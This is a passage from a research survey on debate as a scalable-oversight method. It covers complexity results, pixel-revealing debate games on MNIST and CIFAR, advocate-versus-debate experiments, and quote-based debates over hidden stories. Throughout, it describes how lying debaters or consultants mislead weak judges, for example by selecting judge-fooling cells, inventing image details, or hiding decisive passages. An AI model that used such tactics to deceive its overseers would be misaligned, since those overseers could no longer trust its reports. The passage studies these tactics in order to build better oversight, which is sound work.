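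*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any question that a circuit of simple logic gates can answer. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the pointer, the gate's value and its two inputs. The XOR of 784 pixels can be computed with 783 two-input gates, so the judge reads 10 bits to find the gate and 3 bits to check it. At most two of those 13 bits are pixels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the answer depends on all n pixels, the judge has to read at least log2(n) bits, which is about 10 here, so 13 is close to the minimum. In Kovařík and Carey's model, where debaters only reveal features, the same question takes 784 turns from each debater.

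The saving depends on having a circuit that everyone accepts as correct. Nobody has one for "is this digit a 5?"

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest debate, with one move each, by the formula

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question, x is what Alice says, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's verdict. When the moves are revealed cells of an image, Alice's position is that she has cells such that no reply changes the verdict. This sounds like an exact certificate, but it is a weaker claim. A certificate has to hold for every completion of the hidden cells, while Bob can reply only with true cells of this one image. If each side reveals two of 784 pixels, Bob has 305,371 possible replies, few enough for a computer with the image and the judge to try them all.

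The formula also concerns the judge's verdict, which may be wrong. Take the ten black pixels again, with Kovařík and Carey's judge and five pixels for each side. A liar who denies that all ten are black can reveal any five other pixels, and no reply raises the judge's estimate of the probability that all ten are black above 1/32. The liar's opening is therefore unbeatable, although no certificate exists for a false answer. When both sides reveal the same number of pixels and the judge ignores the order, at most one side, honest or not, can have an unbeatable opening. If both had one and played it, the judge would have to give two different verdicts on the same set of pixels.

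### Right verdicts from uninformative features

Even a debate that always ends with the right verdict may involve features that carry no information by themselves. Wäldchen and colleagues use this to show why their bound on the precision of Merlin's features doesn't carry over to debate. A version of their example has eight images, each with two numbered features:

| Boats | Islands |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
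| 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
| 5 and 6 | 6 and 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 8 and 1 |

Every number occurs in one boat image and one island image, so each feature has a precision of 1/2 for the true class. Merlin always reveals the number listed first. If Arthur sees two different numbers, they identify the image. If he sees only one, he assumes it is the number listed first for its image.

Suppose the image is the boat with 3 and 4. Merlin reveals 3. If Morgana reveals 4, Arthur recognises the boat. If she reveals 3, as Merlin did, or reveals nothing, Arthur assumes that the image starts with 3 and again answers "boat". She can't mislead him about any of the eight images. If Arthur had judged her features separately from Merlin's, she could have made him answer "island" by revealing 4.

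So perfect accuracy in debate doesn't guarantee that the honest side's features are informative. A judge trained beforehand on random pixels, like the one in Irving and colleagues' game, couldn't have learned such a convention with the honest debater.

### Checking a little of a large input

Refuting a claim with one feature also requires an opponent who knows which part of the claim is false. This is easy in feature debate, because both debaters see everything. In harder problems, the opponent may know only that some part is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows when a random check is enough in such cases.

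In their example, Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it, and she says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. So if Bob checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie, and eleven independent picks raise that to about 96%. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false one would overturn the result, and Bob may have to check all 50.

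Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her sub-claims and the debate continues on that. If Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ at each of d levels, about ρ^d repetitions are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this means on the order of a thousand repetitions, compared with 9.5 billion sub-claims if each claim has 99 parts. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. However, the restriction makes some true claims unusable. For example, if the limit is ρ = 4, an honest debater couldn't argue that all ten pixels are black by listing them, because one wrong pixel would overturn the conclusion.

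*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) also uses two competing programs, but to give the judge evidence that neither program selected. The judge must decide which of two models makes fewer mistakes, and checking the correct answers is expensive. Checking a prediction about a protein, for instance, may require a laboratory experiment. The most useful inputs to check are those on which the models disagree, but these may be so rare that random sampling is unlikely to find one.

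Their first tool lets the judge verify a sum over a huge set. Applied to the number of dark pixels in an image of 1,024 pixels, it would work like this. One program states the total and the totals for the two halves. If the total is false, at least one half must be false as well, and the other program points to it. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after ten rounds there is one pixel left for the judge to check. (Irving and colleagues had described the same kind of halving for counting prime numbers.)

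The second tool produces a random sample. The judge puts all possible inputs in a fixed order and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The programs find the input at that point on the cumulative probability scale, and the judge uses the first tool to confirm that it is correct. The random number determines the input, so the judge can safely treat the input as random.

The programs also report the true answers for the sampled inputs. If they disagree, the judge checks one disputed value and believes the program that was right about it. This single check is enough for the judge to pick, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any ε > 0. If there were only one program, the judge would have to check almost every possible input.

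Canetti and colleagues assume that one of the programs is honest, though they think the guarantees often survive when both are just competing. The programs' running time may also have to grow exponentially with the number of features, and under standard assumptions no general method avoids this. The programs can run efficiently in some special cases, such as when each model depends on only about log2(d) of the d features (about ten of 784 black-or-white pixels) and everyone knows which ones.

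Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In their protocols, a single untrusted program proves its answer to a judge who makes only a few spot-checks. One kind of protocol works if the answer would stay the same after a small share of the underlying facts changed. If that share is 1%, the version with the fewest checks needs on the order of 100. Another kind needs only one check, but the facts have to follow a simple algebraic pattern, a polynomial of low degree.

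Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. For example, if the computation is the XOR of 784 unrelated pixels, one false pixel changes the answer. Checking one pixel at random has a 1 in 784 chance of finding it, but an opponent who has seen the image can point to it.

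## Experiments in which debaters reveal pixels

In Irving and colleagues' 2018 digit game, a judge that saw four random pixels of an MNIST digit identified it correctly 48.2% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the four pixels, the honest debater won 85.2% of the games. With six pixels, the figures were 59.4% and 88.9%. These results are still the best-known evidence that debate over revealed features favours the honest debater. A 2026 study suggests that most of such a gain can be achieved without an opponent.

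### The digit game

Irving and colleagues first trained the judge to recognise digits from four or six pixels, which a program picked at random from the nonzero pixels (those with ink on them). The judge received only the positions and brightness of these pixels, and it stayed fixed after this training. Irving and colleagues chose not to train it on debates because that requires the true classes, and debate is meant to help when nobody knows them.

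One debater then had to be honest and the other had to lie. Before each move, a program simulated 10,000 ways the game could continue and used the judge's scores to see who would win. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, comes from programs that play Go. The debaters could run the search on the test images with full access to the judge, so they represent nearly perfect players, and trained debaters might play less well.

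In the main version of the game, both debaters name a class before either reveals a pixel. The judge compares its scores for the two named classes and ignores the other eight. The liar may pick any of the nine wrong digits, so the program played a separate game for each, and the honest debater had to win all nine to win the image. Because the searches are noisy, taking the liar's best result out of nine would overstate the liar's strength, so Irving and colleagues averaged three runs for each lie. Without this averaging, the honest debater won 83.8% of the time with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

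In the other version, the liar names nothing in advance and wins if the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Honest debater moves | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | first | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | second | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | first | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | second | 81.5% | 90.4% |

When the liar didn't have to commit, the honest debater won only 59.7% of the time with four pixels and 74.4% with six, averaged over who moves first. This is still better than random pixels, but most of the advantage is gone.

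### Why the liar has to commit

In an example from Irving and colleagues, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 5 and a 6 share. The honest debater replies with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink. If the liar has committed to 6, the honest debater wins. If not, the liar can steer the judge towards another digit that has ink in both places.

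With commitment, the honest debater must be able to beat each of the nine lies but can use a different strategy against each, whereas without commitment a single strategy has to beat all nine at once. The difference matters only because the debaters choose the pixels. On any fixed set of pixels, the true class outscores each of the nine others exactly when it is the judge's top choice, so the two versions of the game would give the same result.

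Commitment also makes the order of play less important. The debater who moves second has the last word, and could use any plan that wins when moving first by ignoring the opening move. Without commitment, the honest debater did 17 points better moving second than moving first in games with four pixels, and 14 points better in games with six. With commitment, the difference was 3 points in both cases.

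### Why 8 and 9 make good lies

The judge's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues think the rules of the game probably cause this. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, and much of the ink in a 5 lies where an 8 would also have ink. The best evidence against the 8 is the blank paper where its remaining strokes should be, and the honest debater wasn't allowed to show it. So an honest debater might do better than 88.9% if the rules allowed blank pixels, although that would give the liar more options too.

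### Cat or dog with one pixel

Irving and colleagues also built a website for a version with people in all three roles. Only the two debaters see the photograph, which shows a cat or a dog. They can say whatever they like and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater can reveal only one pixel, which is guaranteed to be true. A random draw decides who argues for which animal, so one of them has to lie.

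In their example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass behind a dog. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and then Alice reveals that pixel.

Revealing one pixel can test claims about many, just as a single gate was enough to refute a false claim about a circuit. Alice can describe as many pixels as she likes, and if Bob doesn't use his one pixel to refute her, the judge has reason to believe her.

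The honest player usually won when people at OpenAI played the game informally. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because it is hard to invent a detailed lie under pressure. They published no count of wins and left formal experiments to later work. The result may reflect the limits of human players more than the merits of debate, since a capable program might be able to invent all the details of a consistent false image instantly. Revealing a pixel can settle its colour, but two debaters can agree that it is pale and still disagree about whether it shows a whisker or light reflecting off the fur.

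### Adding a lone advocate

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it couldn't show whether a single advocate choosing pixels would have done as well. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares debate with a single advocate.

The researchers shrank images from three collections with ten classes each: MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They divided each image into 36 cells, of which the judge sees four. Each of the 58,905 ways to choose the four cells gives a mask in which every hidden cell is zero. They also made a "whitened" version of each collection, in which all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values can do no better than guess on these versions, so the judge has to recognise more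 complex patterns.

The players in this game are not instructed to be honest. The advocate names whichever class it can get the judge to score highest and reveals cells to support it. In consultancy, the advocate picks all four cells. In debate, the advocate picks two, and an opponent picks the other two to try to lower the judge's score for the advocate's class. Each player either reveals both cells in one turn, or the two alternate, revealing one cell at a time.

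This leads to two measures of success:

- Selection accuracy is how often the class that the advocate names is the true class.
- Judge accuracy is how often the judge's own top choice, given what it sees, is the true class.

The researchers treat selection accuracy as the main measure because people would use the advocate's answer in practice. Selection accuracy is high when the true answer is the easiest one to convince the judge of.

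Four cells could in principle be enough for the judge to classify an image correctly. When a program chose the cells that best supported the answer of a network that had seen the whole image, the judge was right 99.2% of the time on MNIST and 70.2% on CIFAR-10, almost as often as that network. But as the work on overinterpretation showed, a judge can also be very confident when it sees only a meaningless subset of the pixels, and an advocate is free to look for such subsets.

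### How hard the advocate searches

The researchers controlled the players' strength with quantilization, in which a player ranks its options and picks at random from the best k. With k = 1, it always takes the best option. As k grows, the player becomes weaker, and when k includes every option, it picks at random from all of them. A lone advocate names the class whose best k masks have the highest average score, then picks one of those masks at random to show.

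Suppose the image is a 4. The judge's confidence, averaged over all masks, is 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 9. But the best mask for a 9 scores 0.99, and the best mask for a 4 scores 0.98. The strongest possible advocate will therefore name 9, while the weakest will name 4.

The first experiments used a judge trained on random masks and then frozen, as in 2018. The table's first column gives the accuracy of a network that sees the whole image. Another column gives the judge's accuracy on one random mask, and the rest give selection accuracy. "Average of all masks" is the weakest advocate, and the last two columns show players at full strength.

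| Images | Whole image | One random mask | Average of all masks | Lone advocate | Debate, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7% | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5% | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
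| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the lone advocate searched harder, the accuracy of its chosen class fell on all six versions, by 3 to 23 points. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly steady, and at full strength debate beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points. But even with both players at their best common setting, debate beat the average of all masks by only a small margin, less than 3 points overall and less than 1 point on four of the six versions.

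The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly keeps the advocate away from the rare masks that fool the judge. An advocate who controls only two of the four cells can't assemble such a mask if the opponent chooses the other two to disrupt it. This protection is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than finding the flaw in an argument and showing it to the judge.

Debate has even less of an advantage in judge accuracy. Consultancy was ahead on four of the six versions when each protocol used its best setting. The opponent picks its cells to hurt the advocate's case, so when only four cells are revealed, half of the evidence may do little to help the judge identify the true class.

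### Voting over random subsets

Averaging the judge's outputs over random masks raised accuracy on MNIST from 60.6% to 93.5%, without anyone choosing which pixels to reveal. A single random mask often fails to reveal the important part of a digit, but the resulting errors differ from mask to mask and largely cancel out.

In 2020, Levine and Feizi's *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* proposed a similar method to defend against someone who alters a few pixels. A classifier labels many small random subsets of an image, and the class with the most votes wins. With 36 cells and four visible at a time, any one cell appears in only a ninth of the subsets, so altering it can move at most a ninth of the votes from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner leads by more than two ninths, or about 22 percentage points, no change to a single cell can alter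 the result. For two cells, the necessary lead is about 43 points. Levine and Feizi later used blocks or bands of neighbouring pixels instead of scattered ones, to defend against an attacker who covers part of the image with a patch.

This guarantee covers the output of the vote, not the true class. It works in the opposite way to a revealed certificate, because no small group of cells decides the answer. As with any classifier that tolerates small edits, this rules out small global certificates.

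Voting gives an interested party nothing to select, but it can't replace selected evidence in every setting. Over many random subsets, the judge sees the whole image, four cells at a time. A network can do this with little compute. In one of the 2026 experiments, averaging 256 masks was nearly as accurate as averaging all 58,905. But a person who has time to look at only four cells can't use this method. The random subsets also have to contain some evidence, and as *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* points out, random lines from a book will rarely answer a specific question about it.

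Averaging may also explain much of the gain in the 2018 results. In the 2026 game on MNIST, debate was 35 points more accurate than one random mask, about the same gain as Irving and colleagues reported, and averaging alone provided 33 of those points. Irving and colleagues didn't report what averaging would have done for their judge, and their game differs in several ways, including its use of single inked pixels. But their debaters consulted the judge thousands of times before every move, so a single judgment from one random subset was a weak baseline.

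### Judges trained on the game

A frozen judge treats the visible cells as a random sample, but the theoretical case for debate assumes a judge that accounts for the players having chosen them. The researchers therefore trained new judges on the games. At each step, the players searched for their best moves against the current judge, and training then moved the judge's answer towards the true class. Exact search would have been too slow, so every protocol was limited to 1,296 combinations per image.

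This kind of training probably can't produce the simplest private code between advocate and judge here, in which a cell's position means "4" regardless of its contents. The advocate has no answer of its own to signal, because it just picks whatever the judge scores highest. It would therefore reveal that cell in every image, and the judge would soon learn to ignore it.

The table shows the MNIST results for consultancy and for debates in which each debater takes one turn. In some versions of debate, the opponent must also name a class and tries to get the judge to score it above the advocate's class.

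| Protocol | Judge sees only cells: judge accuracy | Judge sees only cells: selection accuracy | Judge also sees named classes: both accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | 94.4% |
| Debate, opponent names no class | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3–93.4% |
| Debate, opponent names a class in advance | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Debate, opponent names a class at the end | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |

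Debate no longer had any clear advantage. Its best result with these judges was 76.2% selection accuracy on whitened FashionMNIST, compared with 75.5% for consultancy. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, debate reached 46.0% and consultancy 44.9% with the same amount of search. The researchers estimate that this difference isn't statistically significant.

Training the judge helped the lone advocate because it removed the weaknesses the advocate had been exploiting. On whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy with a trained judge reached 76.6% in a later run, while averaging a similar judge over random masks gave 64.6%. So selected evidence can be much better than averaging over random masks if the judge has learned what to expect from a selector. On CIFAR-10 the difference was small, at 47.0% against 46.1%.

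When the judge could see the named classes, its accuracy was almost identical to the advocate's. It had learned to accept the advocate's claim most of the time, but it scored false claims low enough, often enough, that honesty was still the better strategy. Information about who had revealed each cell made little difference in this setting, though it mattered more when the judge saw only the cells. In debates where the opponent named no class, shuffling the cells to hide who had revealed them lowered the judge's accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% with one turn each, and from 85.2% to 73.7% with two.

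Games in which each player had two turns were nearly always worse than games with one turn each, and the researchers found no clear explanation. Limited search may be the reason. Players in the longer games considered only six cells at each turn, and with a frozen judge and exact search, the longer games had been about as good as the shorter ones.

The training target also mattered. When judges were trained to predict only whether the advocate's claim was correct, selection accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, for ten of the thirteen judges, even though training error kept falling. Presumably the judges learned to answer "no" to everything, so the advocate gained nothing by naming the true class, and "no" was then correct nine times out of ten.

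### When both sides name the same class

The 58.4% in the table is slightly below what a judge gets from one random mask, although the advocate in those debates named the true class 93.8% of the time. In this version, both players name a class before revealing anything, and the opponent may name the same class as the advocate. The payoff is the judge's score for the advocate's class minus its score for the opponent's. If the advocate names the right class and any other class would lose to it, the opponent does best by naming the right class too. The payoff is then zero whatever the players reveal, so neither has a reason to reveal anything useful.

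In the 2018 digit game, the debaters couldn't agree because one of them had to name a wrong digit. But Irving and colleagues want real debaters to be free to agree, and they hope that both will end up telling the truth. If they agree, their answer may well be right, but the revealed features don't support it, and anyone who later treats those features as evidence will be misled.

The 2026 researchers don't want to force the debaters to disagree, because for open questions nobody can reliably decide whether two answers are really different. Instead, the opponent names a class only after all the cells are visible. The opponent can still agree with the advocate, but the advocate no longer knows in advance that the payoff will be zero, so it has to reveal cells that support its class. Judge accuracy rose to 87.8%.

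### What small judges can't test

The 2026 results are a good reason to doubt the usual reading of the 2018 experiment, but a weaker reason to doubt debate in general. In theory, debate helps a judge with little computing power by breaking a long argument into steps that the judge can check. A small network looking at four cells is classifying a strange picture, not following steps. The players contribute no reasoning because they only search for cells that the judge responds well to.

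The researchers tried a minimal form of argument by letting the players attach a symbol, 0 or 1, to every cell they revealed. The symbols had no preset meaning, so the players had to develop any use for them during training. They mostly used them to repeat the class that the advocate had already named, and accuracy barely changed. Better judges might get more out of such symbols, and the researchers don't rule out that debate has a real advantage with larger models and more complex images.

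### Debating pictures in words

Kovařík and Carey mention that Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier in 2019. *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) and *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) use debate to explain a classifier's output rather than to find the true class.

Vision-language models can argue about a picture in words, like the people in the cat-or-dog game. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had four such models debate questions about images before a judge that could read text but couldn't see the images. They ran debates only where two models gave different answers, so each defended its own answer. The judge received the question, a description of the image from each debater and two rounds of arguments. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single model instead.

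| Model | Judge after debate | Judge after consultancy | Model's own accuracy on disputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

Choosing between the two debaters at random would give an accuracy of roughly 42%, the average of the models' own accuracies, so the judge clearly learned something from the debates. Except for Qwen2.5-VL, models acting as lone consultants persuaded the judge far more often than they were right. In debate, each model's win rate was close to its accuracy.

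The comparison still favours debate in one respect, because a judge in debate gets both models' answers and descriptions, while a judge in consultancy gets only one model's. When that model is Molmo-O, its answer is wrong on more than two thirds of these questions. For the strongest model, debate added only 0.6 points. A fairer test of the arguments would give the judge both answers and both descriptions but no debate. The judge was also a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, while the debaters had about 7 billion parameters each. It was weaker than the debaters only because it couldn't see, and it may have solved some of the problems itself from the descriptions.

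Earlier comparisons were less favourable to debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate, consultancy and a judge answering alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that 2024 work extending such tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images found a smaller advantage for debate over consultancy than tests with hidden texts had. The 2026 paper also warns that consultancy can look weaker than it is if the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't have given. Adhikari and Lapata avoid this problem, as do the experiments with image cells, where the advocate chooses its own class.

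Unlike a revealed pixel, a debater's statement about the image isn't guaranteed to be accurate. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can invent details of the image and mislead a judge that can't see it. They suggest giving the judge partial access to the image, which would serve a purpose similar to the single revealed pixel in the cat-or-dog game. This would help only if the judge used that access well. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites findings that models judging answers about images prefer the more informative answer even when it contradicts the image. On one benchmark, giving them the image raised their accuracy by less than 5%.

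Some methods called debate have a different structure. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) combines models that propose solutions to visual problems with others that check them and give feedback. It was 2–7% more accurate than earlier methods of the same kind. But its models work together towards a common answer, so the result doesn't show how well a judge would resist a model that was trying to mislead it.

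## Selected quotations as evidence in debates about texts

Suppose a judge has to answer a question about a short story without reading it. Two debaters who have read it show the judge short quotations, and a program confirms that each one occurs in the text. As with the true pixels in the digit game, the debaters can't invent quotations but can choose the most misleading ones. Quotations are easier for people to interpret than pixels, though.

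The check is also easier to get around than a check on a pixel. A debater could quote "sell the ship" from "Mara swore she would never sell the ship", and a program that only looks for matching words would approve it. The judge usually also hears arguments about the quotations, and nobody verifies those arguments. An experiment therefore has to separate quotations from arguments before we can learn much from it about revealed features.

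### One sentence for each answer

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues used quotations without arguments. Their questions came from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English reading exams for Chinese students. For each possible answer, right or wrong, a program picked the sentence it predicted would make a judge model most likely to choose that answer. People then saw the question, the possible answers and that one sentence. The table shows how often they chose the answer the sentence was meant to support.

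| Sentence shown | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| chosen by a program | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |
| chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |

Right answers were easier to support, but on RACE this was mostly because people already favoured them. There, the program's sentence multiplied the odds of choosing a right answer by 2.7 and a wrong one by 2.4. On DREAM the factors were 4.5 and 1.4, so the sentence helped right answers much more than wrong ones.

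A judge model could be swayed much further. In one DREAM dialogue, two people discuss whether machines will come to resemble humans, and the question is what they are talking about. For each of the three answers, a program found a line that made the judge more than 99% confident in that answer. The judge was BERT, which is long outdated, but the example shows that one text can contain convincing evidence for several incompatible answers.

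The sentences also worked on judge models that the programs hadn't been trained to convince, unlike the pixel subsets in *Overinterpretation*. On RACE, programs that learned to predict the judge model's reactions swayed people more often than programs that queried the model directly to find the best sentence. Perez and colleagues suggest that the direct search sometimes found sentences that exploited quirks of the model.

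In another test, people saw the sentences selected for all the answers together, about a fifth of the passage. With the best program for each dataset, they answered 73.2% of the RACE questions and 83.8% of the DREAM questions correctly, compared with 82.3% and 93.0% when they read the whole passage. Neutral selection, which picked sentences only for their similarity to the question, did nearly as well, at 69.7% and 79.1%. With the program that did best on DREAM, people answered 69.9% of the RACE questions correctly, about the same as with neutral selection. With only 100 questions per dataset, there is little sign that rival selectors gave people better evidence than a simple search would have.

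### Debates about hidden stories

Most later experiments used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words, and the early results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people write one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, and found that reading both didn't help judges choose. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). All judges saw quotations from the passage and had up to five minutes per judgment to consult the passage itself. They were right 74.8% of the time when given only the quotations and 72.2% of the time when also given the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

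These judges had little time but could search the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The debaters were people, most of them from a university debate team. Each could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. A lone consultant got twice as much space and had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

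In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. At each turn, a debater wrote 16 drafts, and another model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies had three rounds and a 900-word limit.

| Who argued, who judged | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the whole story |
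|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, people (2023) | – | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4, people (2023) | – | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, people (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, language model (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate was better than consultancy in three of the four rows. The exception may reflect GPT-4's weakness as a debater in 2023. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at lying, so in consultancy, judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

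Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive raised the accuracy of language-model judges, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. All these models are now several generations old, but *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used the same basic design, with QuALITY stories hidden from the judge.

### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues gave a GPT-4-Turbo judge quotations only, arguments only, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations only and lowest with arguments only, in both debate and consultancy. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because the arguments helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

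Kenton and colleagues conclude from this test that verified quotations, more than argument, made the judges accurate, and they doubt that such a checking tool will be available in realistic oversight. The test used one model as judge, but results from human judges are similar. In the two-turn study, adding arguments to quotations did not help. The same study reports that quotations had raised accuracy in the single-turn study. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

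Without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different plot, and a judge who can't see the story would have no way to tell. But verification helps only if the judge heeds it. Khan and colleagues marked every quotation as verified or unverified and told the judges to trust only the verified ones, but language-model judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

More quotation doesn't necessarily help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultancies 5.8%, yet judges did better in debates. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges in consultancies most often made mistakes because they couldn't get the consultant to reveal the decisive passage. When a consultant shows no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate,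 an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage.

This only works if the honest debater finds the right passage. Khan and colleagues read through every debate in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all, for instance because it depended on the story as a whole. (A debate could have both problems.)

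Some of debate's advantage comes from making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant argue for the answer it would have given anyway. On three reading tasks with hidden texts, that answer was right 88% of the time. Judges were then more accurate with a consultant than with a debate in which one side likewise argued for its own answer. Judges of the debates were much better at noticing when that answer was wrong, but they also rejected more right answers.

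None of these studies gave judges the same quotations in debate and in consultancy. The nearest comparison is with double consultancy, in which the judge hears one consultant for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained some models to win debates and others to succeed as consultants. When each side has only one turn, the two formats look identical to the judge because neither side can respond to the other. Judges were equally accurate in both formats before training, but afterwards they were more accurate with the models trained for debate. Training to face an opponent therefore seems to have improved the models' arguments, even without rebuttals. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better quotations.

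### Judges who can see everything but lack skill

A judge who can't see a story might answer questions about it easily after reading it. Kenton and colleagues confirmed this on their three reading tasks, where every judge model did best when it was given the text. Debate was next best for all but the weakest judge. Only experiments that hide the text resemble the case of a judge who sees four pixels of a digit. In many proposed uses of debate, the judge could look at everything but lacks the skill or knowledge to assess it, so results from hidden texts may not carry over.

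The 2024 results were much weaker without hidden texts. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate general-knowledge and reasoning questions before a weaker judge, Claude 2, which did no better than when it answered alone. Kenton and colleagues found little or no advantage for debate over a judge alone on mathematics, science and logic questions. They read 12 debates about artificial logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong, and in 11 the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case, but the judge didn't use this.

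Newer models haven't removed the difficulty. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden source to quote. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%, and the debate group started lower than the consultancy group. The final nine-point difference between the groups could easily be chance, since the five human experiments had about 100 judgments each.

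Accuracy on related questions that the debate hadn't covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the data don't support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit also transferred to those questions. Results for language-model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop wasn't statistically significant.

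Debate may still limit the damage from a misleading consultant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used GPT-4o and a small Qwen model to judge claims about Covid and climate. A consultant arguing for the truth helped them more than a debate did, but one arguing for a falsehood sharply reduced their accuracy.

### Checking a critique or taking it as testimony

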